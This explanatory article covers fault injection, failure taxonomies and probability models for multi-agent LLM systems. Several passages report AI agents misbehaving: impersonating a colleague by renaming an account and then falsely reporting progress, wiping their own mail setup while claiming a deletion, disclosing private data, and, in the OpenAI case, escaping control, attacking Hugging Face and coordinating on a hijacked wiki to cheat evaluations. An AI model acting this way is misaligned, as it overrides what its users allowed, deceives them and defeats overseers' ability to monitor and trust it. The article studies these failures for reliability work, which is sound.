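# Fault injection and failure modelling for multi-agent LLM systems

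## Faults, errors and failures in systems of language-model agents

Fault injection means deliberately putting a fault into a working system and observing what follows. Engineers developed it for computer hardware, extended it to software and networks, and have recently begun to apply it to systems built from large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM agent is a language model that acts over several steps and has a role, a context (the text it works from) and usually tools, such as a web browser or a database connection. The software around the model, which *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness, builds that context, calls the tools and keeps track of state. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that exchange messages to complete a shared task.

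For example, a small system might answer questions about an online shop. Someone asks how many March orders customers in Norway sent back, and the correct answer is 42. A planner turns the question into a request to search the orders table for rows with the country Norway, a date in March and the status "returned". A worker writes and runs the database query, then sends on a count with the rows it found as evidence. A verifier compares the evidence with the question, then releases or rejects the answer.

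A system's topology is the pattern of who passes information to whom. When a planner passes work to a worker, which passes its results to a verifier, the agents form a chain. In a hierarchy, a supervisor hands out the work and receives the results, so one agent would do both the planning and the checking. If the verifier can send a doubtful count back to the worker, the system contains a loop. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) uses the general notation, a graph whose nodes are agents and whose edges join agents that can exchange messages. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on a chain very like the shop's (planner, worker, verifier and a final decision agent), a hierarchy, and a layout they call flat. The flat layout adds a direct path from the worker to the decision agent, so evidence lost on the way to the verifier can still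 reach the decision agent.

### From fault to failure

Dependable computing, the study of when people can justifiably trust a computer system, distinguishes between failures, errors and faults, which everyday speech mixes up. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the delivered service deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

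Suppose the shop's database tool returns at most 30 rows per reply. The worker receives 30 of the 42 Norwegian orders, counts them, and holds "30" in its context as the full count. The verifier counts the attached rows, also gets 30, and releases the answer. The row limit is the fault, the false count in the worker's context is the error, and the wrong answer on the user's screen is the failure.

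The limit may have been there for months. A question about Iceland, with 12 returns, gets a correct answer. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant until some input activates it. Dormant faults are one reason a system can pass its tests but fail in use.

The chain also repeats inside the system. When the tool delivers a truncated reply, it has failed, and its failure is an external fault for the worker. When the worker sends "30", it has failed too, and its failure is a fault for the verifier. Where the fault lies therefore depends on where one draws the boundary, and on judgement. A database administrator might defend the limit as sensible and blame the worker for counting rows instead of asking the database for a total. This ambiguity also appears in practice. Wang and colleagues had a language model trace failed runs back to the step where the trouble began, and in 37 of 88 runs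 it chose an earlier step than the one human labellers had marked as decisive. Part of that gap comes from a difference in definition, since the humans were looking for the step whose correction would have saved the run.

Wang and colleagues describe a run in which a fault led to an error and then to a failure. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, it renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The fault was the decision to rename an account when the agent could have searched the directory. The error was the false record that Alex had received the question. The failure was that the run ended with nothing done and the account still under the wrong name.

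Not every error causes a failure. The verifier might run its own count and catch the discrepancy, or the user might only want to know whether returns exceeded ten, in which case 30 and 42 give the same answer. The verifier's count is a form of redundancy, which works only if the worker and verifier make mistakes independently. If both run on the same underlying model, and that model interprets "returned" as "refunded", the verifier will confirm the worker's mistake. Avižienis and colleagues call such faults "related faults", and they call failures caused by indistinguishable errors "common-mode failures".

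### The classical fault classes

Engineers have long classified component failures by the behaviour that other components can observe. Lecture notes from UNSW Sydney list crash, omission, timing and response failures, and the usual set also includes Byzantine failures. The same names can be used for faults, because one component's failure becomes a fault for the next.

| Class | What the component does | In the shop example |
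|---|---|---|
| Crash | Works correctly, then halts | The worker's process dies before it runs the query |
| Omission | Keeps running but fails to send or receive a message | The worker finds the 42 orders, but sends no reply |
| Timing | Responds outside the allowed interval | The count arrives after the verifier has stopped waiting |
| Value | Responds in time with wrong content | The worker sends 30 |
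| Byzantine | Behaves arbitrarily, including inconsistently | The worker sends 42 to the verifier and 30 to the planner |

Course slides from George Mason University reproduce a more detailed scheme by the computer scientist Flaviu Cristian, which adds the state-transition failure, meaning a wrong effect on stored data. This class would include a worker that returned the right count but also changed the status of some orders, as well as the renamed chat account. For agents with permission to act, such a failure can matter more than a wrong answer, because the damage remains after the run ends.

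The Byzantine class takes its name from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which studies components that send conflicting information to different parts of a system. In the problem, generals must agree by messenger on whether to attack, while traitors among them may send anything to anyone. With three generals and one traitor, no method works. In the shop example, the verifier receives 42 from the worker, but the planner reports receiving 30 from the worker. The verifier can't tell whether the worker sent two different numbers or the planner is misreporting the one it received, because the verifier sees the same messages in both cases.

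Coping with *m* traitors takes at least 3*m* + 1 generals. With four generals and one traitor, the commander sends an order to three lieutenants, and each lieutenant forwards what he received to the other two. Each then obeys the majority of the three values he holds. Signed messages that nobody can forge remove this minimum, because a planner agent could no longer alter a worker agent's figure unnoticed.

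The theorem guarantees that the agents agree, but a user of the shop system also needs the count to be correct. Lamport and colleagues assume that a loyal general carries out his algorithm correctly. A language-model agent can try to follow its instructions and still get the count wrong. If the protocol then spread that number correctly, every agent would agree on the wrong count of 30. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* therefore classifies agents as reliable, faulty or adversarial, instead of only loyal or traitorous.

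### Well-formed messages with wrong meanings

Conventional distributed software has defences against most of the faults in the table. Checksums detect damaged data, timers detect late replies, retransmission replaces lost packets, and a fixed message format lets the receiver reject a reply with a missing field. Agents coordinate largely in natural language, which offers much less to check. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) argues that failures in these systems therefore usually appear as invented facts, misread instructions and drifting reasoning rather than crashes, and the software raises no exception.

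Systems without language models also produce wrong content. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes a service at Netflix that returned a temporary error, which a cache then stored and served to other clients. With language-model agents, programs can test less of the content. A false message such as "Customers in Norway returned 30 of their March orders; the rows are attached" can arrive on time, parse, and match the attached rows, so only a check against the database would expose it.

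Zhou and colleagues measured how often failures go unnoticed at first when messages between agents are lost or corrupted. They intercepted messages on 100 benchmark tasks, including web shopping, software repair and office work, and counted a failure as silent if the run continued without immediate rejection or termination and failed later. None of the failures was silent when the final hand-over of evidence never arrived, compared with 26.3% when the evidence arrived with its meaning altered and 76.2% when it arrived readable but incomplete.

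The last number measures how often checking failed, and users would have received a wrong answer less often than that. In the case that Zhou and colleagues work through, the verifier accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence, but the answer still matched the expected one. The run counted as a failure because the task also required supporting evidence.

The word "silent" can also cause confusion because it has two meanings. Avižienis and colleagues use it for a component that delivers no output, and call a failure without a warning "unsignaled". Current work on agents uses "silent" for a failure without a warning, so a silent failure in Zhou's sense may involve a lot of output.

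Wang and colleagues identify further departures from classical practice. Ordinary software attaches a key to a request so that the receiver can discard duplicates. An agent's model writes the request afresh each time, so a key derived from the first version may not match the second. A stored item can pass every integrity check and still be false, because its correctness depends on where it came from and what it means. Restoring an agent to an earlier state does not reverse a payment it has already made. Their results give some reason for optimism about detection, because in 72% of 95 failed runs the record contained evidence against the error before the failure occurred, although the agents mostly did not act on it.

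### Fault injection and chaos engineering

Engineers produce faults deliberately because many are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for. According to Zhou and colleagues, early tools emulated hardware faults by altering the state of processors and memory, and later ones targeted distributed software. FATE made a program's input and output operations fail, NetEm introduced loss, delay, duplication and corruption into real network traffic, and Gremlin disturbed the messages between the small services that make up a large web application.

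Chaos engineering grew out of Chaos Monkey, a Netflix tool that randomly shuts down virtual machines running the company's live services. It runs only during working hours, when engineers can respond. Netflix used it to push engineers to design services that survive the loss of a machine, and according to Basiri and colleagues, they came to do so routinely. Netflix later rehearsed the loss of an entire Amazon data-centre region.

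Breaking things at random would not have amounted to a method. Basiri and colleagues describe an experiment in four steps:

1. Define the steady state, a measurable output that shows the system is behaving normally.
2. Hypothesise that the steady state will continue in both a control group and an experimental group.
3. Introduce a disturbance of a kind that happens in the real world, such as a server crash or a severed connection.
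4. Try to disprove the hypothesis by looking for a difference between the groups.

Netflix's main steady-state measure is the number of videos that users start each second, which follows a predictable curve over the day. Basiri and colleagues give the example of testing the bookmark service, which records where a viewer stopped. Engineers would make every bookmark request fail for a small group of users and compare their rate of video starts with that of a control group. If the rates match, the fallback works and viewers are starting videos from the beginning. If they differ, the service is critical, although it was thought to be minor.

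According to Zhang, Morin and colleagues (2018) in *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling*, chaos engineering differs from traditional fault injection mainly in its setting. Traditional injection is usually done offline on a test system, whereas chaos engineering disturbs the live system. This tests the system under real traffic and at real scale, but risks corrupting data, annoying users and losing money.

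For the shop system, the steady state could be the share of a fixed set of questions that it answers correctly. The hypothesis would be that this share holds, and the disturbance would be a truncated database reply. Choosing a measure was easier for Netflix, because video starts fall when the service breaks. The shop system could keep giving the same number of answers per minute while the answers became wrong, so its steady state has to measure correctness, which requires questions with known answers. The model may also answer the same question differently on different days, so disturbed and undisturbed runs have to be compared statistically.

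Owotogbe's doctoral research plan, *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering* (2025), proposed applying chaos engineering to multi-agent systems but had no experimental results yet. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applied it to LLM agents, using configurable sets of faults modelled on those of production systems.

### Where the injected faults come from

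An experimenter still has to choose the disturbance. Basiri and colleagues recommend sampling from everything that might happen in the real world, starting with the causes of past outages. This is manageable for a server but much harder for an agent that can misread a sentence in countless ways, and researchers have tried different approaches.

The most direct way to specify a fault is for a person to write it as a rule or template. Jia and colleagues inject 15 types of fault this way. Some are mechanical, such as deleting early messages from an agent's history. Others use a second language model, which might rewrite "Sort by revenue descending" as "Organize the data appropriately". These faults are still hand-designed, because a person decided in advance what kind of damage the second model should do. People can also base hand-designed faults on records of past incidents. *Tool-Calling LLM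 Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes an injector for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. Its fault model follows the distribution of incidents mined from 1,774 code repositories.

A learned fault generator takes the forms of the faults from data as well. Someone trains a model on past faults and uses it to produce similar new ones. For the shop, the training data might be a year of the worker's faulty queries. The generator could then produce mistakes that no engineer would have thought to write, but it would have little basis for producing kinds of mistakes that don't appear in that year's logs.

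A learned adversary replaces one of the agents, say the worker, and is rewarded whenever the system fails, for instance each time the verifier releases a wrong count. Training pushes it towards the errors that the verifier is worst at catching. This can uncover a serious weakness quickly, but it does not show how often an honest worker would trigger the same weakness.

With any of these choices, the faults that designers assume may differ from the faults that occur in operation. Avižienis and colleagues call this a lack of "fault assumption coverage". A shop system hardened against crashes and late replies may do very well in every experiment that injects them, and still wrongly report 30 returned orders the next time someone asks about Norway.

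## What goes wrong in observed multi-agent runs

Injecting realistic faults requires a record of what goes wrong when nobody interferes. The closest records come from researchers who collected ordinary runs, mostly on benchmarks, and described what the agents did in the runs that failed. Accounts from live use contain more surprising failures, but they don't show how often each kind occurs.

### The MAST taxonomy

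*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which much of the later work refers to. The researchers ran seven multi-agent frameworks on benchmark tasks and saved a trace of each run, the full record of messages and actions. Two of the frameworks, MetaGPT and ChatDev, imitate a software company, with agents playing managers, programmers and testers. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 87%, but they can't be used to rank the frameworks, which were tested on different benchmarks.

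Human experts read 150 traces without a fixed list of problems to look for. They noted whatever went wrong, compared notes across traces and merged similar ones, a method that social scientists call grounded theory. To test the resulting definitions, annotators labelled the same traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the wording before the next round. They ended with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects agreement for luck:

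κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 0.88 is high, but it measures agreement among people who had worked out the definitions together. People who only received the definitions might agree less.

Reading traces by hand is slow, so Cemri and colleagues gave the definitions to a language model and used it as a judge to label more than 1,600 traces. The judge matched the human labels 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. Kappa is lower because it corrects for chance agreement, which is high when most modes are absent from most traces. Solving the formula for *p*ₑ gives a chance agreement of about 74%. Kappa was 0.79 on systems not used to build the taxonomy.

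MAST has 14 failure modes in three categories. The table gives each mode's share of labels in the latest version, with an example from the online shop's planner, worker and verifier.

| Category | Mode | Illustration | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification | The user asks about March, but the planner requests the whole quarter | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | The worker releases the answer itself, which is the verifier's job | 1.5% |
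| | Step repetition | The worker keeps running a query that has already succeeded | 15.7% |
| | Loss of conversation history | The worker forgets a corrected date range and returns to the old one | 2.8% |
| | Unaware of termination conditions | The agents keep talking after they have settled the answer | 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Conversation reset | The dialogue restarts midway and loses its earlier conclusions | 2.2% |
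| | Failing to ask for clarification | The worker guesses whether "March" means the order date or the return date | 6.8% |
| | Task derailment | The worker starts investigating why customers return shoes | 7.4% |
| | Information withholding | The worker sees a notice that the tool cut off its reply, but doesn't pass it on | 0.85% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | The verifier reports a discrepancy and the worker resends the same count | 1.9% |
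| | Reasoning-action mismatch | The worker decides to filter by country, then runs the query without the filter | 13.2% |
| Task verification | Premature termination | The system answers before the query has finished | 6.2% |
| | No or incomplete verification | The verifier checks only that the answer is a number | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | The verifier checks the count against the database, misreads the result and approves 30 | 9.1% |

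In one case, ChatDev's agents wrote a chess program that passed superficial checks such as compiling but failed when run, because no agent had tested it against the rules of chess.

System design accounts for about 44% of labels, inter-agent misalignment for 32% and task verification for 24%. An earlier version, based on about 200 traces, gave 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes those earlier figures.

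The shares add up to 100% because they are percentages of labels, not runs. Multiplying a share by the average number of labels per run gives a rate per run. Step repetition would occur in about 47% of runs if they averaged three labels each, and in about 24% if they averaged one and a half. Cemri and colleagues also give counts per 100 runs, which suit a fault model better. They report labels in successful runs too, so a MAST label marks something undesirable that may or may not have caused the run to fail.

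### Failures that develop between rounds

MAST labels apply to a run as a whole. Suppose three agents discuss the Norwegian returns, and at first two answer 30 and the third gives the correct answer, 42. After reading each other's replies, all three answer 30. A MAST annotator could record that two agents ignored another's input, but that label would not show that the third agent abandoned the correct answer in the second round, or that no agent consulted the database between rounds.

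*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) presents a taxonomy of failures in debates among three, five or seven agents, mostly running on open-weight models. In most tasks, each agent first answered alone and stated its confidence. In later rounds, it saw the others' answers and explanations and could revise its own. A debate ended when the agents agreed or reached the round limit, usually five. If they still disagreed, a moderator chose an answer. Of 7,300 runs on questions in medicine, finance, ethics, programming and other subjects, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. The taxonomy is based on the 3,211 of these that lasted more than one round.

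A language model summarised each failed run and proposed short descriptions of what had gone wrong. The pipeline sorted the descriptions into six broad categories and clustered those that didn't fit to find missing labels. To check the resulting taxonomy, three people described the failures in each of 200 runs without seeing it, and 93.4% of the errors they named fitted one of its detailed labels.

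| Category | Share of failed runs | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 94.9% | Someone offers a correction, but the group keeps its original misreading |
| Consensus | 83.4% | Agents agree because the others agree |
| Coordination | 53.0% | The moderator selects the wrong answer from those on offer |
| Tool and evidence use | 44.5% | An agent retrieves a relevant fact and nobody uses it |
| Reasoning | 43.3% | An agent misreads the question |
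| Communication | 14.2% | Two agents interpret the question differently without noticing |

These percentages are shares of runs, and they add up to far more than 100% because one run can have several labels. Pitre and colleagues also found that new errors peaked in round two, when agents first saw each other's answers. Groups that started with a wrong majority reached the right answer only about a third of the time, while groups that started with a correct majority lost it in about 9% of cases. Larger groups overrode a correct minority more often, in 11.4% of debates with three agents and 17.7% with seven.

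The comparison with successful debates is harder to interpret. Pitre and colleagues labelled 500 successful debates and found at least one error in 91.2%. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both successes and failures, whereas premature consensus appeared in 20% of successes and 71% of failures. They conclude that successful debates differ from failed ones in whether agents recover from mistakes.

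Their method probably exaggerates that difference. They labelled failed runs with a prompt that assumed a failure, but used a prompt that withheld the outcome for successful runs. Some definitions also depend on the outcome. "Failed recovery after disagreement" requires that the group did not reach the correct answer, so a successful run can never receive that label. In a separate experiment, Pitre and colleagues paired a correct and an incorrect debate on each of 152 questions and had a model label both without being told which was correct. Premature consensus appeared almost equally often in the correct and incorrect debates. Agreeing too early may still cause failures, but the gap between 20% and 71% is weak evidence that it does.

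The researchers also varied the design of the system while holding the questions fixed, which gives stronger evidence about what causes failures. On two sets of questions that required facts from several documents, letting agents retrieve evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven made no significant difference. These results come from debates over questions with a definite answer, and Pitre and colleagues say that agents working through shared files or long chains of tools may fail in other ways.

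### Evidence from live use

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and access to a chat server, then let twenty AI researchers interact with them for two weeks. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, but other people could talk to it too. The team invited participants to try to break the agents, so some participants were in effect injecting faults by hand.

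One researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a password secret from Ash's owner, and later to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After the researcher insisted and approved a drastic solution, Ash wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The owner had to reinstall the mail software, and could still see the email on the provider's website. The missing tool was a dormant fault that the request activated, and Ash's false record of a deletion was the error.

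In another case, an agent refused to reveal a Social Security number from an email but disclosed it when asked for the whole email. Shapira and colleagues also report some attacks that the agents resisted. They did not try to estimate failure rates, since a single example is enough to show that a vulnerability exists.

In describing their setup, the researchers also report that scheduled tasks frequently failed to run and that agents often got stuck installing software until a person stepped in. These ordinary omission faults and configuration problems don't appear among the eleven main case studies, because the researchers were looking for failures specific to autonomous agents. A fault model built only from the case studies would therefore leave out some of the most common problems in the experiment. Ordinary faults also occur in production. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* cites a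 catalogue of 63 incidents that includes runaway loops, unlimited retries and exhausted budgets.

OpenAI's incidents in 2026 were more serious. In July, its agents escaped the company's control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on the attack in August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists among its lessons that reward hacking (scoring well in ways the task's designers did not intend) is common in training and evaluations, and that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment.

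OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for software developers and used it as a message board. They exchanged tips there on how to cheat on the tasks OpenAI was using to evaluate them (Fortune, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

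The wiki case fits MAST poorly. In MAST, inter-agent misalignment means that agents coordinate badly, but these agents coordinated well toward something their developers did not want. They also used a channel outside any intended topology, so an experimenter who intercepts only the official messages between agents could not reproduce this failure.

OpenAI had not made the wiki incident public when outside researchers reconstructed it from the site's edit history. The company said that the incident was similar to cases it had already disclosed and that the industry lacked a standard for such disclosures. Leaving out similar cases may be a reasonable policy for informing the public, but it makes incidents impossible to count, because one published case may represent many. Published accounts also often lack detail. METR, which evaluates AI models, lists 24 incidents from public sources in *Documented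 AI Agent Incidents* and notes that many are hard to grade because information is limited. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what incident reports should include and what developers should keep for investigators.

### From a failure label to an injectable fault

MAST describes what agents did, whereas MAS-FIRE's taxonomy lists faults to inject. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) finds no unified fault taxonomy or injection mechanism that covers tools, memory, communication and security. Failure labels can't fill that gap directly, because many of them name symptoms rather than causes.

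*LumiMAS* (2025), a system for monitoring agents, maps known causes to MAST modes. Task derailment, for example, can result from a hallucination, poisoned memory, or malicious instructions in either a user's request or material that the agent reads. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, notes that an agent "stuck in a loop" may be repeating a step or suffering a conversation reset, which need different fixes. Step repetition alone could come from a lost message, a tool that returns the same error each time, or a model that fails to track its own progress. In the debate study, access to evidence through retrieval also made premature consensus rarer, so some groups that seemed too quick to agree may have lacked the facts to disagree.

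Some causes of failure have no label of their own among MAST's 14 modes. *MASLab* (2025) tested a framework called AgentVerse, in which a language model must first list a set number of agents in a fixed format. With a fairly small model, Qwen-2.5-14B, format errors accounted for 57% of the incorrect outputs on a mathematics benchmark. An engineer could easily inject this fault by corrupting the list.

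The frequencies also depend on the systems under study. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that act for different people and keep their information private. It finds that step repetition, loss of conversation history and conversation reset require a shared process and do not arise when each agent holds its own context. Those three modes make up about a fifth of MAST's labels. The MAST runs also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may repeat themselves less often and fail in ways that older ones could not.

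The labels themselves are not always reliable. Pitre and colleagues found that language models did poorly when they labelled whole transcripts directly, especially with detailed labels, so they split the work into smaller steps. When a model labelled premature consensus twice under nearly identical definitions, the two passes agreed on 81.2% of debates (kappa 0.62). Where both passes found it, they disagreed in almost a fifth of cases about the starting round, which an injector needs. Researchers also use the codes differently. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes mode 2.4 as agents drifting into different interpretations of a target, while Cemri and colleagues define it as information withholding.

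Information withholding is a useful example of a failure mode that is harder to inject than it sounds. Deleting a sentence is not enough, because the label leaves several things for the experimenter to decide. In one MAST trace, a supervisor told a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent's documentation said that the username had to be a phone number, but the agent did not tell the supervisor. The logins failed and the supervisor gave up.

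| Part of the fault model | What the experimenter must add |
|---|---|
| Cause | Whether the agent overlooked the rule, lost it from its context, hid it on purpose, or sent it in a message that the software cut short |
| Content | A fact that the supervisor needs and cannot easily get elsewhere |
| Place and time | The phone agent's first report after it has read the documentation |
| Duration | Whether the agent also withholds the rule when the supervisor asks for it |
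| Frequency | The chance of withholding each time the agent has such a fact to report |

Where the experimenter should remove the rule depends on which cause of the omission they want to imitate. If they delete it from the message in transit, the phone agent's own history still shows that it sent the rule. The agent may then assume that the supervisor knows, and look elsewhere for the reason that the logins fail. To imitate an agent that never mentioned the rule, the experimenter has to remove it from the reply before the reply enters the agent's history. Zhou and colleagues' work on message faults covers deletion in transit.

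The supervisor in this trace also never asked for clarification, which is a second MAST failure mode. An experimenter should inject the withholding without scripting the supervisor's response, because whether it asks is part of what the experiment measures. Most of MAST's verification modes should not be injected either. A verifier that approves a wrong count has usually failed to stop an earlier fault, so scripting its approval would remove the defence being tested.

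Frequency is the hardest part to fill in. Information withholding makes up 0.85% of MAST's labels. If runs carried three labels on average, it would occur in about 2.6% of them, and if each run offered 20 chances to withhold something important, the probability per chance would be about 0.13%. Both assumptions are only illustrative, and MAST's shares don't supply either number. Datasets such as Who&When, which identify the agent and step responsible for a failure, can help with the place and time, but they would miss cases in which the supervisor guessed the right username and the run succeeded. The true rate may also be well above 0.85%, because an annotator can detect withholding only by noticing that a message lacks something it should have contained.

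## Probability models of failing agents

How often a multi-agent system fails depends on how often each agent fails and on whether agents fail together. If five agents each err on 20% of questions, their majority vote might err on very few questions or on nearly 20% of them, depending on whether the agents err on the same ones. Engineers usually assume that agents fail independently, that some causes make several agents fail together, or that a limited number of agents may behave arbitrarily.

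### Independent failures

Two failures are independent if learning about one does not change the probability of the other. Suppose the shop's planner, worker and verifier each do their part correctly 95% of the time, and any mistake ruins the answer. The chain then succeeds with probability

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857

or 85.7%. Longer chains do much worse. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, calculate that 100 steps with 99% accuracy each succeed together only 36.6% of the time.

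Multiplying three agents' 95% success rates to get 85.7% for the chain is always valid if 95% means the chance that an agent is right when everything before it was right. The result can be wrong if someone measured each agent separately. If the same ambiguous questions confuse all three agents, their mistakes fall in the same runs and the chain succeeds more than 85.7% of the time, up to 95% if all the mistakes coincide.

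The calculation also leaves out the mistakes that the verifier catches. The planner and worker together produce a wrong count in 9.75% of runs. If the verifier rejects 60% of those counts, users see a wrong answer in 3.9% of runs, although they get no answer when the verifier rejects a count.

Voting uses redundancy to cancel mistakes. Suppose five agents answer the same yes-or-no question, each errs 20% of the time, and a program takes the majority answer. The majority is wrong if three, four or five agents err:

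10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵ = 0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.0003 = 0.058

The 10 is the number of ways to choose which three agents err, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose four. If five agents are each wrong 20% of the time, the group is therefore wrong 5.8% of the time. The group's error rate falls towards zero as agents are added, as long as each agent errs less than half the time. On questions with many possible answers, 5.8% is an upper limit, because two agents that agree on the right answer can outvote three that each give a different wrong one.

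### Shared causes

Now keep the 20% error rate, but let 6 of those percentage points come from a cause that strikes all five agents together. They might all read the same database guide, which defines "returned" wrongly. Let *c* = 0.06 be the probability that the shared cause strikes, and let *q* be the rate at which each agent errs independently the rest of the time. The total has to come to 20%, so

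*c* + (1 − *c*)*q* = 0.20, which gives *q* = 0.14 / 0.94 = 0.149

The majority is wrong whenever the shared cause strikes. Otherwise it is wrong if at least three agents err on their own, which the voting formula puts at 0.026 for this value of *q*. The majority's error rate is

0.06 + 0.94 × 0.026 = 0.085

or 8.5%. Adding agents shrinks only the second term, so no number of agents can bring the error rate below 6%.

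| Agents voting | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, 6 points shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 11.6% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 8.5% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 6.2% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 6% |

Errors can also coincide without any single event behind them, because some questions are harder than others. Let *θ* be the agents' error rate on a particular question, and suppose that once the question is fixed they err independently. Averaged over all questions, the probability that two agents both err is

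E[*θ*²] = (E[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*)

Assuming independence gives only the first term, so any variation in difficulty makes errors coincide more often than that assumption predicts. Suppose 80% of questions are easy and the rest are hard, and each agent errs on 5% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones. The average error rate is still 20%, but a majority of five agents is now wrong 18.9% of the time. Adding agents would raise this rate slightly, because a larger group is even more likely to get the hard questions wrong.

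### Evidence from separately written programs

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and chooses the output by vote. Its promised reliability depended on the versions failing independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it was run on a million more. A 28th program, already heavily tested in earlier work,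 supplied the correct answers.

The programs were good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. Independence predicts about 127 such tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson measured the gap with

*z* = (*K* − *nP*) / √(*nP*(1 − *P*))

where *K* is the observed number of joint failures, *n* is the number of tests, and *P* is the probability, calculated from the individual failure rates, that at least two programs fail on one test. The result was 100.51, which means that the observed number lay about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

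About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different results when the computer rounds numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line with the reference point in the middle. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, so contact between them can't explain the shared mistakes.

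Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had concluded only that voting may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, and they had warned that their result might not extend to other programs.

Programs written by AI also tended to fail on the same inputs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 23 models writing in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake of drawing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains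 them. Changing the language or the coding tool did not remove the overlap.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for individual programs to 131 for groups of three. Much of that reduction came from outvoting one very unreliable program, which accounted for more than half of all individual failures. Without it, the individual average would be about 173.

### The independence assumption in the Six Sigma Agent

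Patel and colleagues named the Six Sigma Agent after a manufacturing standard of 3.4 defects per million opportunities. Their system splits a task into small actions and gives each action to five agents, which can run on different models. A program groups similar answers and picks one from the largest group. If the agents disagree too much, the program adds more agents, up to 13. The paper reports that this method reduces a 5% agent error rate to 3.4 errors per million, a 14,700-fold improvement.

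The paper's appendix confirms that this number comes from the voting formula, not from a count of errors. For 13 independent agents, the formula gives about 1.0 errors per million actions; the target is 3.4. Confirming the target by experiment with 95% confidence would take about 880,000 actions without an error. Patel and colleagues do not say how many they tested. Butler and Finelli had already argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such extreme reliability.

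Patel and colleagues defend the independence assumption because the agents use different random seeds and a sampling temperature that varies their answers. This makes the samples independent only once the question is fixed. If the model gets a question wrong on 80% of attempts, most of the 13 agents will almost certainly get it wrong too, even with different seeds.

The paper's own measurements also contradict independence. It reports an error correlation of 0.42 between agents running on the same model, 0.18 after varying the temperature, and 0.08 between different model families. It then gives a formula for correlated errors, which is a version of the common-cause model:

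system error ≤ (1 − *ρ*) × (error if independent) + *ρp*

Here *ρ* is the correlation and *p* is the error rate of one agent. Even with the lowest correlation, the last term is 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004, or 4,000 errors per million. The true rate could be lower, because pairwise correlation does not determine how often seven of 13 agents err together. The beta-binomial model, which lets difficulty vary smoothly between questions, gives about 1,900 errors per million for the same error rate and correlation, but both figures are hundreds of times the advertised rate.

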